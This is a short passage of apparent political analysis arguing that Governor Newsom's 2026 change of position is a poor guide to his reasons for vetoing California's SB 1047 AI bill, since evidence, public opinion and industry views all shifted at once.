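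Newsom's change of position in 2026 is therefore a poor guide to why he vetoed SB 1047. The evidence, public opinion and the companies' views all shifted in the same direction within a few months, and any one of those shifts might have led a governor to change position.
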